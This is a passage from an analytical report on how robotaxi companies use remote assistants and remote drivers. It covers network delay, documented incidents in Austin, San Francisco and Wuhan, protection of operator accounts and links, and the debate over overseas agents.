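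Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case communication delays. His office published the answers below, some of which the companies sent after their letters.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds (US staff); 250 (staff abroad) | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
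| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to agent; 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, which reported their delays in different ways. Waymo gave medians, May Mobility gave the range in which its delays generally fall, and Motional gave separate figures for each direction. Markey's office cites them alongside research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research concerns people who steer remotely, so it does not directly apply to the staff of Motional or Zoox, who don't steer. It does apply to Tesla's operators, but Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

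Delay affects the two kinds of help differently. In remote driving, the speed of the controlled vehicle matters most. If the round-trip delay is half a second, which is about what Waymo's figure for its overseas centres implies, even an operator with instant reflexes cannot affect what the car does during that time, because the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to return. The table assumes a 2,000 kg car. Its last column adds one second for the operator to react, followed by firm braking at 5 metres per second squared.

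| Speed | Distance covered in half a second | Kinetic energy | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.45 m | 0.8 kJ | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 20 kJ | 8.7 m |
| 65 mph | 14.5 m | 844 kJ | 128 m |

The distance a car covers during the delay grows in proportion to its speed, but its energy grows with the square of its speed. At 2, 10 and 65 mph, the car has the same energy as if it had been dropped from 4 centimetres, 1 metre and 43 metres. A limit of 2 mph therefore makes half a second of delay nearly harmless. At 10 mph, the car covers about half its length before a command takes effect, which is enough to hit a bollard or a person who steps out from beside the car. At 65 mph, no plausible improvement in the network would make the operator a good last line of defence, because the distance covered while the operator reacts and the car brakes far exceeds the distance lost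 to delay.

The vehicle may be standing still during remote assistance, but the speed of other road users still matters. ISO's standard defines a measure of the largest error that delay can cause in the observed distance to the fastest-moving other road user. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, a car approaching at 30 mph is 3.4 metres closer than it looks on the screen. The ADS can correct for this error if its sensors cover the approaching car, but at a junction where they do not reach far enough, the assistant has to allow for it. The standard also sets requirements for delay during assistance, whereas Markey's office found no US federal limit.

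Experiments suggest that control gets worse abruptly as delay grows. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, had a program steer a simulated car at 30 km/h using only delayed video from a front camera. They ran six combinations of delay, 30 times each. With video up to 150 milliseconds late, the car completed every route. At 225 milliseconds it completed fewer than half, because the program was correcting for where the car had been, overshooting and then overcorrecting. Delaying the steering commands as well made control worse. Human drivers anticipate bends and this program did not, so the exact threshold will not carry over to them. But because control can fail suddenly, average delay is poor evidence of safety. A link that averages 150 milliseconds may spend part of its time far above that.

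Khalil and Kwon kept each delay constant, but delays on real networks vary. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote control worked better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. The vehicle adds delay too. In a road test, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The lag was usually low but reached 750 milliseconds. The researchers attributed the steering response largely to the vehicle's control system and steering mechanism, which a faster network would not change. They judged their system safe only below 20 km/h. Tesla's cap of about 16 km/h is below that, but a judgement about one test vehicle is weak evidence about another.

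Even with a perfect link, the operator cannot feel the road and misses much of its sound. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. The count does not give a rate per mile, but it shows why the safety driver was useful. Better displays help somewhat. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, had 18 people steer a car-sized vehicle around a short obstacle course. They finished sooner and with less mental effort when the screen combined camera images with a laser-scanner view from above than when it showed the cameras alone. The operators sat in the same car park, so the test did not include a mobile network's delay.

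### When the link fails

A remotely driven car without an ADS has no driver once its connection drops. Vay, a Berlin company, develops and operates remotely driven vehicles. Developers commonly plan for such vehicles to brake to a standstill at once if they lose connection, which can endanger whoever is behind. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) used recorded traffic on a straight urban road to simulate about 186,000 scenes in which the car in front lost its connection and braked. Any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill led to high collision rates. Following drivers have no warning, because they can't see a lost connection as they could a red light or a child at the kerb. The researchers present the simulation as evidence that such crashes are plausible, not as an estimate of how often they would happen.

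Braking more gently gives the driver behind more time, but the car travels further with nobody steering and may leave its lane. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor", the path along which the car would stop if the link failed. The operator's screen shows this path, and the operator must keep it clear while driving. This protects people ahead of the car better than those behind it, and it cannot account for a pedestrian who walks into the corridor after the connection is lost. Ordinary driver-assistance features do not solve the problem of a lost link either, because lane-keeping systems need a supervisor and automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm from an imminent crash.

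*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) questions whether an operator can rely on a vehicle's ADS to take over and pull in. Developers design an ADS for a set of conditions called its operational design domain. If it calls for help at a roadworks site because the site lies outside that domain, nobody can count on it to stop safely there either. The operator would then be relying on the ADS for the most critical manoeuvre just after it had proved unable to cope.

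The researchers propose permitting remote driving and remote assistance only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the link, using a purpose-built system if the ADS cannot do it. The safety argument then rests on equipment in the vehicle rather than on the mobile network, which no vehicle maker controls. The proposal also has serious drawbacks. The researchers concede that such a system would itself amount to high-level automation, and that remote driving could then no longer take a vehicle wherever its ADS cannot go.

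The strength of the objection depends on speed and on what exactly the ADS cannot do. Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all say that their vehicles reach a safe state by themselves if the connection fails. They could reasonably answer that an ADS that cannot tell which lane the cones close may still be able to see them and stop in front of them. That reply is weaker if the vehicle has already entered the site on an agent's advice. A car creeping at 2 mph can stop within centimetres of braking, so losing the link usually leaves it no worse off, unless it stops halfway across a junction or a railway crossing. A safety envelope could prevent this by blocking any manoeuvre unless every point along it is an acceptable place to stop. Neither Tesla nor Waymo mentions such a condition for its slow-speed tools.

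### Choosing between advice and driving

Hans, who works for Vay, and Walter argue that robotaxi companies have chosen remote assistance largely because it is easier to add to an existing ADS. They would start from the situations where the ADS gets stuck. For driverless trucks running between depots, they conclude that remote driving is better at roadworks and crash scenes, and over longer stretches without usable lane markings, because a person can take over the whole driving task. They consider assistance better for decisions such as rerouting around a storm, and where the mobile network is patchy, since a stopped vehicle can wait for an answer. In their analysis, assistance can at best restore the ADS to its normal ability.

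This comparison is based on reasoning rather than an experiment, and it comes partly from a company that sells remote driving. It also assumes that the vehicle must stop before an assistant can help. Waymo's cars usually resolve the situation themselves before an answer arrives, so the interruption to traffic may be smaller than Hans and Walter suppose. Their point about distance is harder to dismiss, because a truck whose ADS has failed on a motorway may need to travel some way to a safe place, and advice cannot move it there.

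Their comparison weighs suitability, cost and network demands, but not how an intruder could misuse remote driving. A company uses the function only in rare recoveries, but it is present in the vehicle on every trip. If agents can only give advice, an intruder who gains access to an agent's desk still has to get a harmful suggestion past the onboard check. With direct control, the intruder can move the car within the envelope, and with full remote driving at traffic speed, there may be no effective onboard limit. An operator that gives up remote driving accepts blocked lanes and longer waits for field staff in exchange for the added protection. The wait may be minutes in a city with crews nearby, but it could be hours on a remote highway, where the network is also least likely to support remote driving.

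## Can wrong advice, or no advice, do harm when nobody outside is driving?

A remote agent who cannot drive a vehicle can still contribute to a dangerous manoeuvre by giving it wrong information. The best-documented case happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is still looking into it and has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

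A school bus had stopped to pick up children on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent its remote agents the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past on the Waymo's side before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

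The NTSB has not determined the cause or explained why the agent answered as they did. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines. A slow connection is also unlikely, because the car had been standing there long enough for four others to pass the bus, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter.

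Waymo's software had made the same mistake without an agent's help. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed the recall in December 2025. In January the car stayed stopped until the agent answered "No", so that answer, rather than the old flaw, appears to have caused it to move.

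It is unknown how often wrong advice contributed to the other school bus incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. The district had asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB added a 25 March incident to its investigation (Talk1370, 2026). In November, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations came after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

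### Why the onboard check did not catch it

The onboard check compares advice with what the vehicle's sensors show. If an agent suggests a path through a parked van, the ADS can refuse because its sensors have detected the van. The agent in Novi supplied a fact that the ADS had requested because it had not settled the matter itself, so it relied more on the answer and was less able to check it.

Illustrative arithmetic shows why an ADS might sensibly accept such an answer. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 99% of the time. A "No" would lower that chance to 1%. If the initial estimate were 99.9%, the same "No" would lower it only to about 91%, and the vehicle should stay where it is. But with an estimate that high, the ADS would have little reason to send the question. Waymo has not published how its ADS weighs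 an agent's answer against its own evidence.

Even a 1% chance of a wrong answer may be too high here, because waiting takes a minute and a wrong answer could kill a child. An ADS could require a second opinion before it passes anything that might be a school bus. Two agents would both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but they would be looking at the same video, and whatever misled the first might mislead the second. The second opinion would also double the staff time for each question.

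Questions about meaning are especially hard to check. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written before the NTSB published its account, Koopman points out that a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something quite different from one on a post. He expects systems that rely heavily on machine learning to struggle with such rare rules. These are also the cases where a developer would most want to ask a person.

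### How far collision avoidance goes

All seven companies that answered Markey said their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Waymo, which gave the most precise answer, wrote that requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, because the ADS brakes and swerves itself, whatever an agent has told it. Nothing in the Austin case contradicts that, since the car hit nobody and would presumably have braked for a child it saw.

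In the same letter, Waymo says the ADS is designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions" and can refuse any guidance "it deems unsafe". The answer in Austin was not a path, and the ADS evidently did not treat it as unsafe. Zoox goes further by promising to ignore guidance that conflicts with the actual scene, but no ADS can do this for a part of the scene that it has misread or cannot see.

The school bus law makes drivers stop even when they see no child, because one may step out from behind the bus too late for anyone to brake. An ADS that passes the bus while watching for children gives up that safety margin and relies on its reactions. On 23 January a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Shepardson's account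 of the crash mentions no remote agent. The crash shows that an ADS can react quickly and still hit someone who appears at short range.

An ADS also cannot reject advice to enter a closed road if it does not recognise the closure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). In one incident, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101. Waymo then filed two recalls, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic, and followed a collision involving an officer. Neither article mentions remote agents, so these were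 probably the ADS's own errors, but the same failures of recognition would also lead it to accept bad advice.

### A dishonest agent or a stolen account

The agent in Novi may have made a mistake, but a dishonest agent, or an intruder using an agent's account, could give the same answer on purpose. In the arithmetic above, the ADS could safely defer because agents were nearly always right. That assumption fails for someone who lies whenever a lie would do damage, and the vehicle cannot tell from a single answer whether the agent is honest.

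| What the person sends | What the onboard check can do | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A path that would hit something | Refuse or delay it, if the sensors detect the object | A collision with something the sensors miss |
| A false fact, such as "the signals are off" | Little, if the ADS has no firm evidence of its own | An illegal manoeuvre, or entry to a closed road |
| A new destination | Nothing, since any address the vehicle can reach is a valid trip | A passenger or a load in the wrong place |
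| An instruction to stop or wait | Nothing, since standing still counts as safe | A blocked lane or junction |

Not every company's staff have all four powers, but the last row probably applies in some form to every fleet. The check is meant to prevent unsafe movement and does not stop a vehicle from staying still, so someone who wants to obstruct traffic does not have to defeat it.

The harm from a blocked road depends on who needs to get past. During a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a street mid-U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a police officer contacted Waymo by scanning a code on the car, got in, and drove it into a garage. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and police reported no serious consequences.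 The car blocked the street by accident and Waymo's staff helped clear it, but a hostile agent could choose when to block a street and would not help clear it.

One agent's reach is limited, however. Software assigns the cases at Waymo and Tesla, so a dishonest agent cannot choose which car to mislead. If each request took 30 seconds, one person could mislead at most 120 vehicles an hour. Both companies also log these sessions. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which would soon stop an agent who told obvious lies, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. A single wrong answer at a well-chosen moment would be much harder to distinguish from an honest error.

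### San Francisco, December 2025

Vehicles can also cause trouble when no advice arrives. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at the unlit junctions and others in the middle of them, so drivers had to swerve around the cars.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requests for confirmation came in that a backlog formed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that the first signals failed around noon and that the cars had no notable difficulty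 for hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a vehicle that cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Emergency workers moved two cars. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it is an upper limit on the stops caused by the backlog.

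The filing also qualifies Waymo's later assurance to Markey that the ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers. At dark signals, Waymo's cars "wait until their requests are addressed". Both statements can be true, because a car can proceed without a reply to some kinds of request but must wait for a reply to others. An overall average hides the second kind, which can bring a fleet to a halt.

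Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic signals without power, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, credits the company for explaining itself but thinks it should have anticipated the problem. Smith notes in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026) that a federal advisory committee had warned a year earlier about driverless vehicles at failed signals, and about power cuts that slow their communication with human advisers. He adds that this outage affected only part of one city, and that an earthquake or a mass evacuation would be far worse.

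### How a queue outgrows the people answering it

Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025) describes the San Francisco backlog as saturation, meaning that demand exceeds what a system can handle. An illustrative example based on the roughly 70 agents and 3,000 cars that Waymo reported in February 2026 shows how suddenly this can happen. The other figures are assumptions because Waymo has not published its request rate or how long an agent needs for each request.

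Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars sends a request once every ten minutes, 300 arrive every minute and the backlog grows by 160 a minute.

If waiting cars send no further requests, the backlog grows more slowly over time, because fewer cars are driving and running into new problems. It levels off when the cars still driving send 140 requests a minute. At one request per car every ten minutes, that means 1,400 cars driving and 1,600 standing still, each for about 11 minutes (1,600 divided by 140). Most of the backlog builds up in about half an hour.

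| Each car asks after driving for | Requests a minute at the start | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Time until a car has its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50 | About 25 | 30 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 100 | About 50 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 2,300 | 16 minutes |

The threshold is about one request per car every 21 minutes, which is 3,000 cars divided by 140 answers a minute. As long as cars ask less often than that, doubling the number of requests makes almost no difference to anyone's wait. If they ask more often, over half the fleet can end up stopped in the road. A company that watched only its average response time would therefore get little warning.

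San Francisco differed from this example. If all 70 agents had been free to help the 829 cars in the affected area, each car would have had to request help about every six minutes to overwhelm them. That rate is plausible where the traffic lights are out at one junction after another. But the agents were also serving other cities, and some may not have been certified for this kind of request, so less frequent requests could have overwhelmed them.

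In the same example, 150 agents could keep up if each car asked for help every ten minutes, but the company would have to pay more than twice as many people for a rare emergency. If each car asked every 30 minutes instead, the queue would clear without extra staff, though the ADS would decide more cases alone. Waymo's regional marking should achieve roughly this reduction. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary, which also reduces the number of requests. Hurrying the agents is the worst option, because a rushed agent is more likely to give the wrong answer.

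The order in which cars get answers matters too. Smith observed in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam means freeing certain cars first, but a system that handles each request separately may send its next answer to a car that is still blocked.

### Wuhan, March 2026

In San Francisco the cars could still reach Waymo, but the agents could not keep up. A fleet may also lose contact altogether. Late on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of busy roads in Wuhan, in central China. A traffic police officer estimated that at least 100 cars stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Apollo Go had over 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China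 as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so perhaps a tenth of them stopped. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out in moving traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Police recorded no injuries.

The police blamed a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the technology pages of the Chinese news site ifeng, attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. This explanation is credible, but the article cites no official finding to confirm it. The article also reports several rear-end collisions and says that neither the emergency button nor the phone in the cars brought effective help. Service in Wuhan was still suspended in July.

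If that account is right, the cars behaved as programmed when they lost contact, and created a hazard on the city's ring roads. Stopping in a live lane may be a reasonable last resort for one car with a broken sensor, but it is a poor response to a server fault, which can affect a hundred working cars at once. Waymo, Aurora and other companies say their vehicles can pull over safely without a connection. Aurora says the same applies when a specialist fails to respond "for whatever reason", which covers an overloaded control room. Neither Waymo nor Aurora has published tests of a whole fleet losing help at once.

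The design of this fallback also determines what an intruder could do without getting the vehicles to accept any command. If cars stop where they are when they lose contact, anyone who can interrupt the servers or the network can block roads across a city. Encryption and authentication do not prevent this, because the attacker only has to cut off communication. To avoid such blockages, the ADS on board must be able to move the car out of the traffic lane without outside help.

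A draft mandatory national standard in China, completed in June 2026, would require the automated driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, without leaving the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网科技. The standard's effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept a stop in the middle of an elevated road as reasonable.

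## How are the operator's account and the link to the vehicle protected?

The onboard check can do little about a false but plausible message, so a fleet also has to control who can send messages to its vehicles. No company has published its full set of controls, so the session described here, in which an agent answers a car stopped at roadworks, combines measures that different companies reported to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026.

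### One session, from login to log

Waymo's letter describes multi-factor authentication backed by hardware, which means that an agent needs a physical device, such as a small security key, as well as a password to log in. Tesla requires the same before an operator can open any connection to a car. A thief who has only the password therefore cannot log in, but might steal the device too, or persuade the company's help desk to replace a "lost" one. None of the seven companies told Markey how it replaces lost devices.

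Waymo allows remote assistance only on company computers that it monitors and that must authenticate to its network, so a stolen password and key should not work from a stranger's laptop. May Mobility's workstations don't allow general web browsing, a common route for malicious software. If such software still gets onto an agent's computer, it can act in the agent's name once the agent has logged in.

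Software assigns cars to agents. Waymo's agents can use only the functions they are certified for, and they cannot give themselves more because they have no access to the systems that enforce this limit. Administrators of those systems can presumably change anyone's rights, so their accounts would be more valuable to an intruder than any agent's.

Before exchanging data, the vehicle and the company's system verify each other's identity. May Mobility does this with mutual TLS, a form of Transport Layer Security, the protocol that protects ordinary web pages. On the web, usually only the site presents a certificate, a digital identity document signed by an authority that the browser trusts. In mutual TLS, both ends present a certificate and prove that they hold its secret key, so an impostor server cannot instruct a shuttle and an impostor vehicle cannot send false video to an agent. The two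 ends also agree on keys to encrypt the traffic, and the receiver can detect any change to a message.

Encryption protects an answer only between the two ends of a connection. If the agent's console connects to a company server, and the server connects to the vehicle, the server has to decrypt each answer and encrypt it again. Whoever controls the server can change the answer, and the vehicle will accept it as genuine. That is why a researcher's break-in to Tesla's servers in 2017 was more serious than the theft of one account. A company could reduce this risk by having the agent's hardware key sign each answer and the vehicle verify the signature. None of the seven letters describes such a check.

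Zoox's vehicles communicate over a private, isolated wireless network that only authorised Zoox devices can access, so someone on the public internet should have no direct way to reach a vehicle. This isolation does not help once an intruder controls an authorised device.

A genuine message can also be dangerous if it arrives late. Suppose the agent approves a turn across a junction, and a fault or an attacker delays the approval by 20 seconds. Encryption does not detect the delay, because nobody has altered the message. An attacker might also record a genuine message and send it again later, which is known as a replay. *On The Road To Security Risk Management in Vehicle Teleoperation Scenarios* (Ndifuna, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, analyses replay as one of three main threats to the link, along with interception and a software flaw in a router. May Mobility's block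 on expired commands deals with both late messages and replays. The time limit has to be longer than the normal delay and shorter than the time a road scene takes to change. May Mobility has not published its limit.

Finally, the company records the session. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool and links the recording to that person's user ID. May Mobility adds every proposal by an agent to the vehicle's log and records the agents' screens, so an intruder would have to alter both to hide a proposal. A log identifies the account that was used, but someone other than its owner may have been at the keyboard.

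### Who gave details and who gave assurances

| Company | Login | Link to the vehicle | Limits on an agent who has logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Personal user ID; nothing further | Not described | No remote driving function to misuse |
| May Mobility | Multi-factor, with a log of attempts | Mutual TLS; expired and unauthorised commands blocked | Regular reviews of access rights |
| Motional | "Modern authentication practices" | "Encrypted in depth" and segmented | Least privilege and separation of duties, without detail |
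| Nuro | "Strong authentication" | Encryption, without detail | "Access controls", without detail |
| Tesla | Hardware-based, for every connection to a car | Authenticated and encrypted | Software assigns cases; safety envelope |
| Waymo | Hardware-backed, on company computers only | Mutually authenticated and encrypted | Software assigns cases; certification unlocks functions |
| Zoox | Multi-factor, for pre-approved people | Encrypted, over a private wireless network | No access to riders' personal information |

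Aurora, Motional and Nuro gave mostly general assurances. Nuro argued that a detailed public answer could create security vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to keep alarm thresholds and network layouts secret, but a weak reason not to name the type of login. Tesla and Waymo named theirs, and a sound login is secure even if attackers know its type. Aurora cited federal guidance, offered Markey's staff a private briefing, and otherwise relied on its trucks having no remote driving function.

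### How far one stolen account could reach

Suppose an intruder gets a working login at the company in the queue example, which has 3,000 cars, 70 agents and 30-second sessions, and the company notices after ten minutes. The damage depends on what the login allows.

| What the login allows | Cars reached in ten minutes | Who chooses the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Answering only requests that software assigns | 20 at most | The company's software |
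| Opening a session with any car, one at a time | 20 at most | The intruder |
| Sending commands to any car by a program, ten a second | All 3,000, within five minutes | The intruder |

The first two logins reach the same number of cars, but one is more dangerous than the other. If software assigns sessions evenly, a particular car's request has about a one in 70 chance of reaching the stolen account. An intruder who can choose any car could wait for one that carries a particular passenger or has stopped on a railway crossing. With the last login, a break-in at one desk puts the whole fleet at risk, and an honest agent doesn't need that power.

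According to Tesla and Waymo, their agents have the first kind of login. May Mobility's letter mentions the rate at which its agents "initiate" sessions, which could mean that agents can open sessions themselves or could just be loose wording.

Like a speed cap, a rule against sessions the vehicle has not requested is safest if the vehicle itself enforces it. But staff then could not reach a car that failed to recognise it needed help, such as one driving into a closed road. A company could make one exception, for an order to pull over, and limit how many cars can receive that order per minute.

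### Genuine logins in the wrong hands

These controls show which account sent a message, but not whether the agent means well, has taken a bribe or is acting under threat.

The companies try to deal with this partly by vetting their agents. Waymo requires a criminal background check and at least five years of clean driving, and it randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. May Mobility searches criminal records in several states and a national sex offender database. These checks should keep out reckless or impaired people, but they are much less likely to identify someone with a clean record who needs money, and they cannot predict whether somebody will later threaten an agent's family.

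Audits work better against repeated misuse than against a single act. Tesla audits selected sessions each week, and Waymo's team leads review samples, but neither company has published the share of sessions it reviews. If reviewers looked at a random 2% of sessions, a single dishonest answer would have a 98% chance of going unreviewed. After 50 such answers in separate sessions, reviewers would have about a 64% chance of having seen at least one. A crash would prompt its own review, but only after the harm had occurred.

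The usual protection against a single dishonest insider is to require two people. Tesla requires two people to load firmware, but it described no second approval for an operator who takes direct control of a car. A second approval doubles the work, so a company would probably reserve it for the riskiest actions. Two people in the same room may know each other or face the same threat, so using an approver at another centre would make collusion harder.

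None of the seven letters reports a stolen account, a corrupt agent or a compromised console. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because Markey did not ask about them. His question about incidents covered crashes, near misses and disengagements (when the ADS stops driving) in which remote assistance played a part.

### Research on the control room

Research on the security of remote operation has lagged behind research on the vehicles. *An Adaptable Security by Design Approach* (2023), a paper published by SAE, said that researchers had "barely considered" it as a separate problem. Ndifuna's thesis covers only the network, although much of the protection described above concerns the operator's station.

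The Volpe Center's *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026) summarises a US Department of Transportation analysis of a hypothetical system in which a remote person gives a driverless truck waypoints to follow and the ADS does the driving. The analysts set out the system's functions and boundaries, worked through realistic attacks, and identified more than 90 threat scenarios. The main routes of attack led to both the control centre and the truck, and included physical and remote access.

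The analysts proposed 24 countermeasures, covering secure communications, authenticated access, better-protected operator workstations, and ways to keep the command link working under attack. In their letters, the companies mention measures of all four kinds, though few mention workstations. The system was a model, and the count of 90 depends on how finely the analysts divided the threats, so it does not show how vulnerable any real fleet is. The more important finding is that a truck that accepts only waypoints still needs a well-defended control room.

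Keeping the link working is also difficult. Waymo's four centres can take over one another's work if a fire or power cut closes one. But if all four depend on the same login service, a fault or attack there would lock out every agent at once. Waymo did not tell Markey whether they do.

### Agents in the Philippines

The most heated argument about remote staff is over where they work. At the hearing in February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey called it a safety issue to have "people overseas influencing American vehicles", citing outdated information, unfamiliar roads and cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). His office later added that overseas work may fall under foreign law instead of US cybersecurity and data protection requirements.

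In *Urging Sec. Duffy to Investigate Foreign Based Remote Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles*, Buddy Carter (2026), a Republican member of the House of Representatives, wrote that foreign-based agents are "not subject to U.S. jurisdiction", may have no allegiance to the United States, and would not face the consequences of a reckless decision. He also asked whether foreign staff can access audio or video from inside the cars. The question is fair, because Waymo agents check cars for occupancy and cleanliness, which presumably requires some view of the cabin.

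Waymo says its controls do not depend on where an agent works. The staff in the Philippines, who work for vendors under Waymo's supervision, must speak English at an upper-intermediate level and retrain every six months. Waymo also pointed to its support for a US Commerce Department rule on foreign vehicle technology, but it describes that rule as covering software and hardware, which is a separate issue from foreign staff.

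Andrew Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends remote assistance as normal and compares it to a taxi driver radioing dispatch about a confusing street. But he thinks location matters, because work across borders makes accountability and oversight harder. Markey (2026) was less absolute in his letter asking NHTSA to investigate than in his remarks at the hearing. In the letter, he granted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard.

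Distance, contracting and foreign law are separate issues in this dispute and need different remedies. Distance adds about a tenth of a second of delay each way, which matters little for advice to a stationary car. It does not weaken a login or an encrypted connection, but a longer route has more points where someone could interrupt the data, and encryption cannot prevent that.

Contracting would raise the same problems in Arizona. A vendor that hires and supervises the agents may learn of a suspected bribe before its client does but hesitate to report it for fear of losing the contract. It also has to tell the client promptly when someone leaves, so that the account can be closed. Waymo limits what a careless vendor can do by controlling the computers and certifications, but its letter does not describe the vendors' duties to report misconduct.

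Only moving the overseas desks would fully solve the problem of foreign law. Carter overstates the problem, since the United States and the Philippines have an extradition treaty and an agent there could face charges. But a US investigator cannot compel a Filipino citizen in the Philippines to testify, as they could an agent in Michigan. A foreign government might also order a vendor to hand over data or access, though neither Markey nor Carter cites a case of this happening. Waymo could reduce the risk by keeping its servers and keys in the United States and giving the overseas desks only a screen and a limited set of answers, but it did not tell Markey where its servers and keys are.

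Legislators have mostly tried to restrict where remote staff work. The BUILD America 250 Act, a federal transport bill, would require remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The requirement would change nothing for Aurora, whose specialists already work in the United States, and it would not apply to Waymo's taxis. A California bill summarised by the California Assembly Transportation Committee covers commercial driverless vehicles more broadly, and requires remote staff to be in the United States and to hold a California driving licence. Under that wording, Waymo's agents in Michigan would need California licences, and contractors' employees could qualify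 on the same terms as Waymo's own staff.

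## Can the driving controls be sealed off in a car that takes software updates?

Laws about where remote assistants may work do not cover the engineers who write the vehicle's software, even though those engineers can change how a whole fleet drives. Companies tend to respond to this concern by describing barriers inside the vehicle. Tesla's Lars Moravy made the strongest such claim at the Senate hearing in February 2026, saying that nobody can access the driving controls from outside the car. Whether that can be true depends on how a vehicle's computers connect to one another and on what has to reach them by radio.

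### Inside the vehicle

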